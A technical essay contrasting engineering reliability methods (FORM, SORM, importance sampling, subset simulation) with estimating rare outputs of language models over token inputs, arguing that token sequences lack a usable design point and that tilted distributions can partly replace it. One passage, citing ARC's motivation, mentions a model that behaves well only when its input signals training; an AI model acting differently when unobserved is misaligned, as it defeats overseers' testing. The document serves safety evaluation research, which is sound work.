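# Why token inputs have no design point, and what structure can partly replace it

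## Background: the design point in engineering and rare outputs in language models

Structural reliability analysis estimates how likely a structure is to fail when its loads and materials are uncertain. It developed in civil engineering in the mid-1970s. The probabilities are usually small, between about 10⁻² and 10⁻⁸ according to Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret (2024), in *UQ[py]Lab user manual*. Two of the field's methods, the first-order and second-order reliability methods (FORM and SORM), find the most probable way for the structure to fail, called the design point, and use it to approximate the overall probability of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes FORM and SORM as perhaps still the most important results behind modern design codes.

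Language models pose nearly the same numerical problem. A model that handles almost every input acceptably may still produce a harmful output on one input in a hundred million, and at the current scale of use, such an input will occur. Estimating this probability by random sampling is as infeasible as estimating a well-built bridge's probability of failure that way. But a design point lies in a continuous space, and a language model's input is a sequence of discrete symbols.

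### The limit-state function and the failure probability

Put the uncertain quantities of a design problem (a wind load, the strength of a steel, the friction of a soil) into a vector x. The limit-state function g(x) turns them into a single number, which is positive while the structure is safe and zero or negative exactly when it fails. For a beam, g can be as simple as strength minus load. The inputs with g = 0 form the limit state, or failure boundary. If f is the joint probability density of the inputs, the probability of failure is the integral of f over the failure region:

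p = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with g(x) ≤ 0

The integral is hard to compute because nobody knows in advance which inputs fail, and so which region to integrate over. In practice, evaluating g also means running a slow computer simulation. A grid is impractical because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, mentions that problems with a thousand variables are not unusual. Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws N inputs from f and counts the failures. Its relative error is about 1/√(Np), regardless of the number of variables, but it needs many simulations when p is small. By Zuev's formula, an error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁴ requires a million simulations, and each further tenfold decrease in p requires ten times as many.

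### Standard normal space and the design point

FORM begins with a change of coordinates. If the inputs are independent normal variables, the analyst subtracts each mean and divides by each standard deviation; non-normal or dependent inputs need a more elaborate transformation, but the aim is the same. The new coordinates u are independent standard normal variables, with density

(2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|u|²/2)

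in d dimensions. This density depends on nothing but the distance |u| from the origin. The origin stands for the typical state of the system, no direction is more likely than another, and the density falls steeply as one moves out. In standard normal space, then, "nearer to the origin" and "more probable" mean the same thing.

The design point is the failure point nearest the origin, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index, β. Breitung (2017) notes in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* that engineers adopted this index largely because it does not depend on how the problem is written. Doubling or cubing g changes its values but does not move the failure boundary, so β stays the same.

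To find the design point, engineers use an iteration known as HL-RF, after Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler. It usually starts at the origin. At the current point u one computes g and its gradient ∇g, and replaces g by the linear function with the same value and slope. The zero set of that linear function is a plane (a line, in two dimensions). One moves to the point of the plane nearest the origin, and repeats. As a formula, with g and ∇g evaluated at the current u:

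next u = [(∇g · u − g) / |∇g|²] ∇g

The iteration stops when u and β change by less than a set tolerance, typically 10⁻³, and g is close to zero. At that point the line from the origin meets the boundary at a right angle; otherwise, moving along the boundary would lead to a closer point. But this solution may be only local, because a boundary with several bulges toward the origin can have several such points. Breitung notes that the search must start from different places to find all the nearest ones.

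### A worked example

Take two standard normal inputs and the limit-state function

g(u₁, u₂) = 6√2 − u₁ − u₂

so that the system fails when the two inputs add up to 8.49 or more. Apart from a factor of √2, this is the linear test problem in the Engineering Risk Analysis Group's *Reliability analysis examples* (2018), a benchmark collection from the Technical University of Munich, with β set to 6.

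At the origin, g equals 8.49. The gradient is (−1, −1), whose squared length is 2. The HL-RF formula gives the next point as −(8.49/2) × (−1, −1) = (4.24, 4.24). Because g is linear, it is zero at this point and the search ends after one step. The distance from the origin is √(4.24² + 4.24²) = 6, so β = 6. Because the boundary is straight, the exact probability of failure is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 6, which is Φ(−6) ≈ 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ draws to estimate this probability to within 10%.

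The example also shows why one point can stand for a whole region, since nearly all the failures lie near the design point, (4.24, 4.24). The input (8.49, 0) is also on the failure boundary, but its density is lower than the design point's by a factor of e^(−18), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Density also falls quickly deeper into the failure region, so the average failure overshoots the boundary by only 0.16. Along the boundary, failures scatter around the design point with a standard deviation of 1.

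### FORM and SORM

FORM applies the straight-line answer to boundaries that are not straight. It replaces the true boundary by the plane that touches it at the design point, and reports

p ≈ Φ(−β)

SORM replaces the boundary by a quadratic surface instead, and corrects for its bending. If κ₁, …, κ₍d−1₎ are the principal curvatures of the boundary at the design point, counted as positive where the boundary bends away from the origin, then Breitung's formula, in the form that Marelli and colleagues give, is

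p ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2)

With β = 6 and one curvature of 0.1, the correction factor is 0.79, which makes little difference. With ten such curvatures it is 0.095, so FORM would overstate the probability about tenfold. Small curvatures can therefore have a large combined effect when there are many dimensions. The formula fails when some κᵢ reaches −1/β, because the boundary then curves as much as the sphere of radius β in that direction and, to second order, no longer has a single nearest point.

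Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, give the conditions under which such formulas can be trusted: a single nearest failure point, a smooth boundary around it with failure on only one side, and enough curvature relative to the sphere to make the minimum definite. In a fixed number of dimensions, the ratio of the SORM estimate to the true probability then tends to 1 as the event becomes rarer. SORM can still work with two design points if both are found. For g = β²/2 − u₁u₂, failure occurs in two opposite corners of the plane, each with a nearest point at distance β. Breitung adds the two SORM contributions and gets √2 · Φ(−β), which agrees with the exact answer in the limit of large β.

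*Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies the method to a problem closer to real use, a slope in which 200 standard normal variables describe how the soil's cohesion and friction vary from place to place. For a weak soil, FORM estimated the probability of collapse at 0.109, using a linear fit to 500 simulations. Direct sampling of 1,000 slopes gave 0.113, with a 95% interval from 0.095 to 0.134. In a separate finite-element program, the slope at the design point was within 1% of the limit of stability. The design point also showed what the most probable failing slope looks like, with cohesion down to 72% of its mean in a zone just below the face. FORM worked well here partly because the logarithm of the safety factor was close to linear in all 200 variables. The comparison with direct sampling was possible because collapse, at about 11%, was not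 a rare event.

### Importance sampling and splitting

When the approximations are too crude, the design point can still guide sampling. Importance sampling draws from a distribution that makes the rare event more likely, here a normal distribution centred on the design point instead of the origin. It then weights each failure by the ratio of the original density to the new one, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In the slope study, with a stronger soil, one of 1,000 ordinary samples produced a collapse, compared with 128 of 300 samples centred on an approximate design point.

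Splitting, which engineers call subset simulation, does not need a design point. It treats the rare event as the last in a series of nested events, each a little rarer than the one before, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Zuev's example is getting m heads in m coin tosses, which has probability 1/2^m, the product of m factors of 1/2 that are each easy to estimate. With a limit-state function, the nested events are "g is below 5", "g is below 3" and so on down to zero. In each round, the algorithm keeps the samples with the lowest g, often the lowest tenth, and copies them. It then moves the copies at random, without letting g rise above the current threshold, and sets the next threshold. If it keeps a tenth each time, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about nine rounds.

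Splitting still relies on g to guide the samples in the right direction. In Breitung's counterexample, a system fails when u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, and the first failure is about a hundred times more probable. But near the origin, his g falls quickly as u₂ increases and slowly as u₁ increases, so the samples move toward the less probable failure. Unlike β, the path of a splitting algorithm depends on how g is written.

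### Tokens, embeddings and logits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. A neural network, nearly always a transformer in present models, combines the embeddings of the whole sequence through a series of layers. The network uses the resulting internal state to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The probability that a token comes next is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so a higher logit makes the token more likely.

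To generate text, the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and computes new logits for the next draw. This is called autoregressive sampling. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If users set the sampling "temperature" to zero, the model always takes the token with the largest logit, so the same input always produces the same output.

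### The rare-output problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from three ingredients: a distribution D over inputs, a model M, and a yes-or-no property of the model's output. The task is to estimate the probability that an input drawn from D leads to an output with the property, when that probability is too small for plain sampling. In the version that they study in detail, M runs at temperature zero and produces one token, and the property is that this token is a particular target t. The quantity to estimate is

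p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D

This is the engineers' failure probability with a sum in place of the integral. The sum adds D(x) over all token sequences x for which the model outputs t. It is finite, but there are too many sequences to check them all. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives more than 10¹²¹ sequences of length 26.

Wu and Hilton deliberately chose simple test cases. The models are small transformers with one, two or four layers. Each of the eight input distributions draws the token at every position independently, for instance from English words weighted by frequency or from fragments of hexadecimal code. The targets have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimator may use as much compute as 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs of the model. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran every model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs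 from each distribution. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest targets are rough.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of work Wu and Hilton did there, gives three reasons for estimating the probability of rare outputs. A model may receive far more inputs in use than in training. The inputs may change, by accident or because an adversary picks them, so that rare ones become common. And a model might behave well only when its input contains signs that it is in training, in which case a sufficiently broad input distribution would give some small probability to the inputs on which it behaves otherwise. ARC concedes that anyone worried about one specific token could filter it out, and that the behaviours of real concern involve long stretches of text or actions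 in the world. The work uses single tokens as a test bed because their true probabilities can be found by brute force.

### The logit margin as a limit-state function

A yes-or-no event gives a search nothing to follow. An engineer who knew only that a bridge had stood or fallen, and not by how much, could not take a gradient. For the single-token problem this difficulty does not arise. The target comes out exactly when its logit exceeds all the others, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the event. One can therefore define the logit margin,

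m(x) = (logit of t) − (largest logit among the other tokens)

which is positive when the model outputs t and negative when it outputs something else. If the target's logit is 3.1 and the highest other logit is 7.4, the margin is −4.3; another input with a margin of −0.2 comes much nearer to producing the target. Setting g(x) = −m(x) gives a limit-state function in the full sense of the word, exact ties aside. It takes one run of the model to compute, and Wu and Hilton already use a logit difference of this kind as the score in their simplest baseline.

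Language models can have a performance function too, but engineers define theirs, g, on standard normal space. In that space, a single distance determines how improbable an input is, which inputs are its neighbours, and in which direction a gradient step should go. A token sequence drawn from D has a probability and a margin, but there is no origin and no built-in distance that relates the two. Token IDs are arbitrary labels, so token 4,001 does not lie between tokens 4,000 and 4,002 in any useful sense. Embeddings are real vectors, but D gives probability only to the finitely many that belong to actual tokens.

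### Random inputs and random outputs

In Wu and Hilton's problem, only the input is random. Much of the later work on rare events in language models instead fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model, sampling its response token by token, will produce something with the property of interest. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), and Liu, Didier and colleagues' *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) all take this form. Liu, Didier and colleagues motivate the problem with the reported 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT receives each day. At that volume, a response with a probability of one in a million would appear thousands of times a day.

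Neither of the two probabilities determines the other. At temperature zero, a given prompt either leads to the target token or does not, so its probability of producing that token is one or zero. Under ordinary sampling (temperature one), the same prompt may have a small chance of producing any token. For a single token, that chance can be computed directly from the logits. With a margin of −10, for example, the target has a probability below e^(−10), or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. With random inputs, the probability is hard to estimate even for a single output token, whereas with random outputs it is hard only when the event depends on a long response. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, just as the number of possible inputs does.

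The score also changes. A long response usually has no single logit margin, so Liu and colleagues define their event with a separate scoring function, typically a trained evaluator that rates the finished text, and a threshold the rating must reach. Their sampling distribution is the model itself, which builds each response from left to right, so a half-written response is a natural point at which to estimate how likely the event has become. Formally, letting D be the output distribution of a generative model turns the second problem into the first, an extension that Wu and Hilton suggest but do not test. Their own distributions draw each token independently, so the tokens already drawn carry no information about which tokens will follow.

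## Theory: which assumptions of the design-point method fail for token sequences

FORM and SORM estimate the probability of a whole failure region from calculations at one point. This works only if the input distribution and the shape of the region meet certain conditions. Wang and colleagues state these conditions, and a distribution over token sequences violates all of them. Generating each token from a normal variable restores the normal distribution but not the geometry that makes the design point useful.

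### The conditions on a continuous failure region

Wang and colleagues assume that the inputs are normally distributed around the origin with the same variance in every direction, and that the failure region has a single point u* nearest the origin.

The boundary near u* must also be smooth, with failure on one side only. Let s be a point's height along the line from the origin through u*, and let v be its sideways displacement from that line. Near u*, the boundary must be the graph of a function s = φ(v) with four continuous derivatives. Every point in a strip of positive thickness immediately above the graph must fail, and no point below the graph may fail over the same range of v.

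Wang and colleagues add two conditions, a "local cap" and "no return". The local cap keeps the boundary from dipping far below the quadratic surface that SORM fits to it. The no-return condition requires every failure point outside the neighbourhood of u* to be farther from the origin than u* by at least a fixed amount. An analyst can check the strip and the cap near u*. But the no-return condition and the absence of failures below the boundary depend on the whole failure region, so an engineer who has found one nearest point and measured its curvatures is still assuming that both hold in places nobody has searched.

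Searches sometimes miss important places. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) applied a method related to splitting to Breitung's counterexample 100 times. The estimates fell into two clusters, depending on whether a run had reached the neighbourhood of the design point.

When the conditions hold, the sideways displacement of failing inputs from u* is approximately normal, with a spread that depends on the curvatures. Their depth beyond the boundary is approximately exponential, with mean 1/β, and independent of the sideways displacement.

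The SORM formula follows from this law. For large β it is the product of three quantities:

- the density at the design point, (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−β²/2);
- the typical depth of the failures, 1/β;
- their sideways extent, (2π)^((d−1)/2) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

In the earlier example with β = 6 and a straight boundary, these are 2.42 × 10⁻⁹, 0.167 and 2.51. Their product is 1.01 × 10⁻⁹, and the exact value is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹. Calculating the probability requires both a density, which comes from the design point, and a volume, which comes from the law.

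Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Rare Events in High Dimensions*, point out that this volume is small because the density falls off steeply from u* into the failure region, not because the density at u* is tiny.

### The same conditions on a set of token sequences

A token distribution D has no density because it puts all its probability on finitely many strings. The lack of a normal distribution is not in itself the obstacle, since Katsevich and Katsevich derive their expansion without transforming to normal variables. Their derivation works for any density proportional to exp(−λz(u)), where z is smooth and λ is large. But it uses the derivatives of z and of the boundary at the most probable failure point, and these are undefined on a set of separate strings.

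Token sequences also have no nearest failure point, because they have no origin to measure from. But Kinnear and DiazDelaO give an equivalent definition of the design point as the failure point with the highest density, and this definition still applies to token sequences. One can look for the failing string x with the highest probability D(x), which means minimizing −log D(x) instead of squared distance from the origin.

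That string need not be unique. If D draws every position independently from the same distribution, all reorderings of a string have the same probability. A failing string of 33 different tokens has 33! ≈ 8.7 × 10³⁶ orderings, and all those that fail are tied. Under a uniform distribution, all failing strings tie. Engineers can handle two or three tied design points by adding up their contributions, as Breitung did. This is less practical with up to 33! candidates, and each contribution would still need a formula for the probability around that string.

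Token sequences have no smooth boundary with failing inputs on one side and safe inputs on the other. Changing one word replaces one string with another, with no strings in between, so a string can fail even when every string one word away from it is safe. The logit margin has values only at isolated strings, and these do not determine a surface or a curvature.

Losing the no-return condition may matter most. In normal space, a failure far from the design point in almost any direction is much less probable, so an analyst can ignore it. Distance between strings, counted in changed tokens, does not control probability in this way. A string that differs from the most probable failing string at all 33 positions may be just as probable, for instance if each word is replaced by another of the same frequency.

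### Generating tokens from normal variables

An engineer would naturally try transforming the inputs, as is done with wind speeds and soil strengths. The most general method is the Rosenblatt transformation, which *Do Rosenblatt and Nataf isoprobabilistic transformations really differ?* (Lebrun and Dutfoy, 2009) defines for a continuous random vector. The transformation takes the variables in some order and replaces each with its conditional cumulative probability given the variables before it, which yields independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. It then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to each number.

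For tokens, the transformation works only in the reverse direction, from normal variables to tokens. For example, a vocabulary might have four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In that order, the cumulative probabilities are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ turns the first three into the cut points −0.25, 0.52 and 1.28. If a standard normal variable u is below −0.25, the token is A; between −0.25 and 0.52, it is B; between 0.52 and 1.28, it is C; above 1.28, it is D. A second normal variable produces the second token in the same way, with new cut points if that token's distribution depends on the first. The cut points divide the plane of the two variables into 16 rectangles, one for each two-token string.

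With 33 positions and the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, the 33-dimensional normal space splits into about 3.6 × 10¹⁵⁴ boxes, one for each string. The normal distribution gives each box exactly the probability that D gives its string, so this construction samples strings exactly and leaves the failure probability unchanged. Applying the limit-state function g, the negative of the logit margin, to the string that u produces gives a function on standard normal space, and FORM seems applicable to it.

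But g is constant on every box, because all points in a box give the same string. Its gradient is therefore zero inside each box and undefined on the walls between boxes, where g jumps. HL-RF, the standard search for the design point, starts at the origin and divides by |∇g|². If the string at the origin has a margin of −4.3, then g = 4.3 and ∇g = 0, so the first step is undefined.

Estimating the gradient from a small finite step does not help. UQpy, an open-source Python library for uncertainty analysis, uses a step of 0.01 by default. Near the origin, that step covers 0.4% of the probability, so with equally likely tokens it would move about 190 places down the vocabulary list. The estimated slope would be the difference between the margins of two unrelated strings, divided by 0.01. With one very common token at the origin, the step might stay inside the box, in which case the estimated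 slope would be zero.

### How the order of the vocabulary determines the reliability index

Even if the analyst were given the correct design point, so that the failed search no longer mattered, the estimate would still depend on the order of the tokens in the vocabulary list.

Reordering the token list can change the FORM estimate even when the model, the distribution and the failure stay the same. Suppose there is a single position and a single failing token of probability 10⁻⁶. If the token is at the end of the list, it occupies all values of u above Φ⁻¹(1 − 10⁻⁶) = 4.75, so β = 4.75 and FORM gives the exact answer, Φ(−4.75) = 10⁻⁶. If the token is in the middle of the list, it occupies an interval about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ wide at the origin, so β ≈ 0 and FORM gives about 0.5, which is 500,000 times too large.

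For a single position, FORM treats everything beyond the design point as failure, so for a token in the second half of the list it returns the total probability of that token and all tokens after it. Moving the token can therefore produce nearly any answer between 10⁻⁶ and 0.5. The strip of failures is too thin to meet the conditions above. If tokens with a total probability of 0.001 stand at or after the failing token, β is 3.09. Under the law around the design point, failures would then have a typical depth of about 0.3, but the failing strip is only 0.0003 thick.

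Another error appears with two positions. Suppose failure requires a particular token of probability 10⁻³ at each position, and both tokens are at the end of the list, the most favourable place. Each variable must then exceed 3.09. The failure region is a quarter-plane, and its corner (3.09, 3.09) is the design point, at distance 3.09 × √2 = 4.37. The true probability is 10⁻⁶, but FORM gives Φ(−4.37) = 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ because it replaces the quarter-plane with a half-plane. SORM cannot correct this because a corner has no curvatures. The error grows when the same total probability is spread over more required tokens, as the lower rows of the table show.

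| Tokens required for failure | Position in the vocabulary list | β | FORM estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, of probability 10⁻⁶ | last | 4.75 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| one, of probability 10⁻⁶ | after 99.9% of the probability | 3.09 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| one, of probability 10⁻⁶ | after 90% of the probability | 1.28 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| one, of probability 10⁻⁶ | middle | 0 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ |
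| two, of probability 10⁻³ each | last | 4.37 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| two, of probability 10⁻³ each | after 90% of the probability | 1.81 | 0.035 | 10⁻⁶ |
| three, of probability 10⁻² each | last | 4.03 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| six, of probability 10⁻¹ each | last | 3.14 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

*Structural Reliability Methods* (Ditlevsen and Madsen, 2005) includes a method for corners that fits several planes at a singular point of the boundary instead of one. Two planes give the exact probability of the quarter-plane, 10⁻³ × 10⁻³. More planes could enclose a token in the middle of the list just as exactly. But an analyst who knows all the sides of the failing box already knows which tokens cause the failure, and can multiply their probabilities without any normal variables.

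The design point may not belong to the most probable failure. Suppose token A, with probability 10⁻³, is at the end of the list, token B, with probability 10⁻⁷, is in the middle, and both cause failure. The nearest failure point is then in B's interval, although A accounts for 99.99% of the failures. A milder form of this problem occurs with continuous inputs. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, notes that the failure point nearest the origin of normal space may not be the most likely one under the original density, because the transformation between the two spaces is nonlinear. *Effects of variable transformations on errors in FORM results* points out that a nonlinear transformation can also make a linear limit-state function nonlinear, and so introduce an error into FORM. The step function that maps normal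 variables to tokens is an extreme case of nonlinearity.

A better token order would help most if each token had a score, failure depended on the sum of the scores, and the list ran from the lowest score to the highest. Moving outward in u would then always move toward failure, and with many small steps the staircase might come close to a smooth slope. But this order requires a useful score for every token, as does a tilted distribution. In a real model, a token's effect also depends on its context. For example, "not" may bring one sentence closer to the target and move another away from it. The order could in principle change with the preceding tokens, but choosing it well would require already knowing a good deal about which strings fail, which is what the method was meant to help find out.

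Fixing the vocabulary order by convention would not solve the problem either, although engineers rely on conventions for a related problem. In an example by Ditlevsen and Madsen, two engineers design a steel cable for the same β of 4.75 from the same load data, but one fits a normal distribution and the other a lognormal one. If the standard deviation of the load is 30% of its mean, the first engineer's cable needs only 63% of the second's strength. Ditlevsen and Madsen therefore want design codes to prescribe the distribution types. An official vocabulary order would likewise make two analysts report the same β, but that β still would not measure how probable the failure is.

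### The order of conditioning

The Rosenblatt transformation also depends on the order of the variables themselves, an effect reliability engineers have studied for decades. Lebrun and Dutfoy give an example with two dependent exponential variables and failure when 8X₁ + 2X₂ is at most 1. Conditioning the second variable on the first gives β = 1.24 and a FORM estimate of 0.107 for the failure probability. The opposite order gives β = 1.17 and an estimate of 0.122. The true probability, which does not depend on the order, is 0.104.

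The difference disappears when the variables have a normal copula, meaning that they depend on one another as jointly normal variables do, whatever their individual distributions. Lebrun and Dutfoy prove that changing the order then only rotates or reflects standard normal space, which moves the design point but leaves β and the curvatures unchanged.

Meinen and Steenbergen (2025), in *Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations*, extended the comparison to systems of up to ten components. All n! orders of n variables are equally valid mathematically, but with a non-normal copula the estimated failure probabilities differed between orders by 10% to 30% in most cases. Using different orders for different components changed the estimate even with a normal copula. In a system of two fully dependent components, the estimate rose from 0.098 to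 0.133, while simulation gave 0.093.

These errors are a nuisance in engineering, but they are small compared with a factor of 500,000. The main difficulty for tokens is that β depends on how the vocabulary is ordered at each position, and that order is arbitrary. Wind speeds, by contrast, have a natural order, since 30 metres per second always lies between 20 and 40. The order of the positions does not affect β if D draws each position independently, as Wu and Hilton's distributions do, because changing it only relabels the coordinates.

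### What reliability texts and software require of the inputs

Definitions in the reliability literature mostly exclude discrete inputs. Ditlevsen and Madsen introduce the transformation to normal space as a one-to-one continuous mapping. For the simplest kind, which transforms each variable separately, they require distribution functions that are increasing and absolutely continuous (each is the integral of a density). A token's distribution function jumps at each token value and is flat in between, so it meets neither requirement. The *Rosenblatt Transformation* page in the documentation of OpenTURNS, another open-source library, describes the map as a diffeomorphism, a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse. The map from normal variables to tokens sends a whole interval to each token, so it has no inverse.

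Software applies the same restrictions. UQpy's FORM routine accepts only continuous distributions for the individual variables. According to Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)*, a gradient-based search needs a unique design point and a limit-state function that is continuous and sufficiently smooth in normal space. *Reliability Methods*, from the manual for Sandia National Laboratories' Dakota package, classes all of Dakota's local searches for the most probable point as gradient-based.

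Lebrun and Dutfoy cite Sklar's theorem that every joint distribution has a copula, which is unique only if the individual distributions are continuous. Otherwise, the joint distribution determines the copula only at the values that the individual distribution functions take. For tokens, those are the corners of the boxes. The dependence between variables inside a box can be chosen freely, and β can change with that choice.

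Vořechovský comes closest to the token problem. His method handles systems for which the analyst learns only whether an input failed, so it does not need a gradient or even a numerical g. It estimates the state of an untested input from the tested inputs near it, so it still needs nearby inputs to behave alike. It also requires continuous inputs and assumes that the failures are not scattered over too many separate regions, each of almost zero probability. Failing strings in the box construction may well be scattered in this way, because tokens that are neighbours in the list may have nothing in common, so a failing box can be surrounded by safe ones.

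### A most probable failing string exists, but no law describes its surroundings

A language model that fails on some string of a given length still has a most probable failure of that length. There are finitely many such strings, so at least one has the highest probability among those that fail. Call such a string x*. It may be hard to find.

The tiny probability of x* is not an objection either. Under a uniform distribution over strings of 33 tokens, each string has probability 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵, far below a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. But the design point of a bridge has probability zero, as does every point under a continuous distribution. Engineers instead use the density at the design point and multiply it by a volume determined by the distribution around that point.

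The corresponding equation for strings is

p = D(x*) × N, where N is the sum of D(x)/D(x*) over all failing strings x.

N is the effective number of failing strings, with each string weighted by its probability relative to that of x*. The equation is exact, but it only restates the definition of p. In normal space, the distance and curvatures at the design point approximately determine the corresponding volume, under the conditions listed above. For strings, no known formula gives N from measurements at x*. N is about 3.6 × 10¹⁴⁸ if p is 10⁻⁶ and D is uniform, and it is 1 if x* is the only failure, but an analyst looking at x* alone could not tell these cases apart.

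There are also too many neighbours of x* to check. The usual measure of closeness is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. A string of 33 tokens over a vocabulary of 48,262 has 33 × 48,261 ≈ 1.6 million neighbours at distance 1, since any position can take any other token. At distance 2 there are 528 pairs of positions and 48,261² ways to change each pair, or about 1.2 × 10¹² strings. Checking every string at distance 1 would take 24 times the computing budget that Wu and Hilton allow their estimators, and checking every string at distance 2 would take nearly 300 times as many runs as they needed for the reference values of one model on one distribution.

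When D is uniform, even checking every string within distance 2 of x* would give little information about p. Those strings have a combined probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴³, while some 99.93% of all strings differ from x* at every one of the 33 positions. Suppose two models behave identically on x* and on all 1.2 trillion strings around it. One never fails on any other string, so its failure probability is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴³, while the other fails on every string that differs from x* at every position, so its failure probability is at least 0.999. This example is artificial, but the problem's definition allows it. In normal space, the no-return condition and the steep fall of the density prevent such a case.

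Real token distributions are not uniform, so a string becomes less probable as rarer tokens replace common ones, but the failures still need not concentrate around x*. Suppose that one common token has probability 0.1 at every position and the other 48,261 share the remaining 0.9 equally. The most probable string is 33 copies of the common token, with probability 10⁻³³. If it fails, it is x*. A random string contains only 3.3 copies on average, and the chance of drawing one within three substitutions of x* is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. If failures have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, practically all of that probability comes from strings farther away. Each replacement divides a string's probability by about 5,400 but can be made in 48,261 ways, so the number of strings grows faster than their individual probability falls.

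A similar difficulty arises in continuous problems with many dimensions. Katsevich and Katsevich show that their approximation generally requires the square of the number of dimensions to be small compared with λ, which is β² for standard normal inputs. Engineers can at least compare those two numbers. For strings, the balance between how much each replacement lowers the probability and how many replacements there are depends on which replacements still produce the failure, which can't be determined from x* and its probability.

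## Theory: what can take the place of a design point in a discrete space

Any replacement for the design point needs an assumption about which strings fail, just as FORM and SORM need a smooth failure boundary. The problem becomes manageable if the tokens' contributions to failure add up, if a few positions decide the outcome, or if inputs rarely depart from a default. Hamming distance gives a bound without any such assumption, but the bound is weak.

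### Additive scores: one tilted distribution for a billion nearest failures

Take strings of 33 positions. Each position independently holds a marked token with probability 0.1, and a string fails if it contains at least 15 marked tokens. A typical string contains three or four. The failure probability is

p = Σ C(33, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(33−k), summed over k from 15 to 33,

which is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The likeliest failures contain exactly 15 marked tokens. These can occupy 1,037,158,320 different sets of positions, each with the same probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so there is no unique nearest failure.

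The calculation is still short, because failure depends only on the count. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) traces this kind of reasoning to Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 found the probability of a histogram by multiplying the probability of one arrangement with that histogram by the number of such arrangements. Here, a histogram records the fraction of positions that each token occupies.

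Sanov's theorem extends the idea to sets of histograms. Draw n tokens independently from a distribution Q, and suppose that the string fails when its histogram lies in a set Π. Then

p ≈ exp(−n × KL(P*‖Q)), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln[P(v)/Q(v)], summed over all tokens v.

The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides, divided by n, approach the same limit as n grows. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far P is from Q, and P* is the distribution in Π (or on its edge) with the smallest relative entropy to Q. *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) calls P* the I-projection, or information projection. P* is the failing histogram closest to Q, much as the design point is the closest failing input. The relative entropy between a standard normal distribution and a copy shifted by a distance β is β²/2, so in that case minimizing relative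 entropy is the same as minimizing distance.

When failure means that an average score s reaches a threshold, P* has a simple form:

P*(v) = Q(v) exp(θ s(v)) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and θ is just large enough to bring the average score to the threshold. This is a tilted distribution, meaning the original distribution reweighted by the exponential of a score. Wu and Hilton point out that tilting gives the best possible trade-off between a high average score and a low relative entropy to the original.

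In the example, marked tokens score 1 and all others score 0. An average score of 15/33 requires a tilt of exp(θ) = 7.5, which raises the probability of a marked token from 0.1 to 0.455 at every position. The tilt gives equal probability to all 1,037,158,320 ways of choosing which 15 of the 33 positions hold marked tokens.

The relative entropy is 0.415 per position, or 13.70 for the whole string, and exp(−13.70) is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶. That is about six times the true probability, but the two missing factors are easy to find for this problem. The tilted distribution produces exactly 15 marked tokens with probability 0.138, and strings with more than 15 add another 14% to the total. The product 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.138 × 1.14 gives the true probability, 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Balsubramani states the general form of the first correction as an exact identity for any n. So the closest histogram, unlike the most probable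 failing string, has a law that describes its surroundings.

The tilted distribution is also good to sample from. About 57% of its strings fail. A failing string with 15 marked tokens gets a weight of 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, and each further marked token divides the weight by 7.5. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 470 samples, compared with about 560 million for plain sampling. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that tilting only shifts the mean when the inputs are normal. Importance sampling centred on the design point is therefore also a form of tilting.

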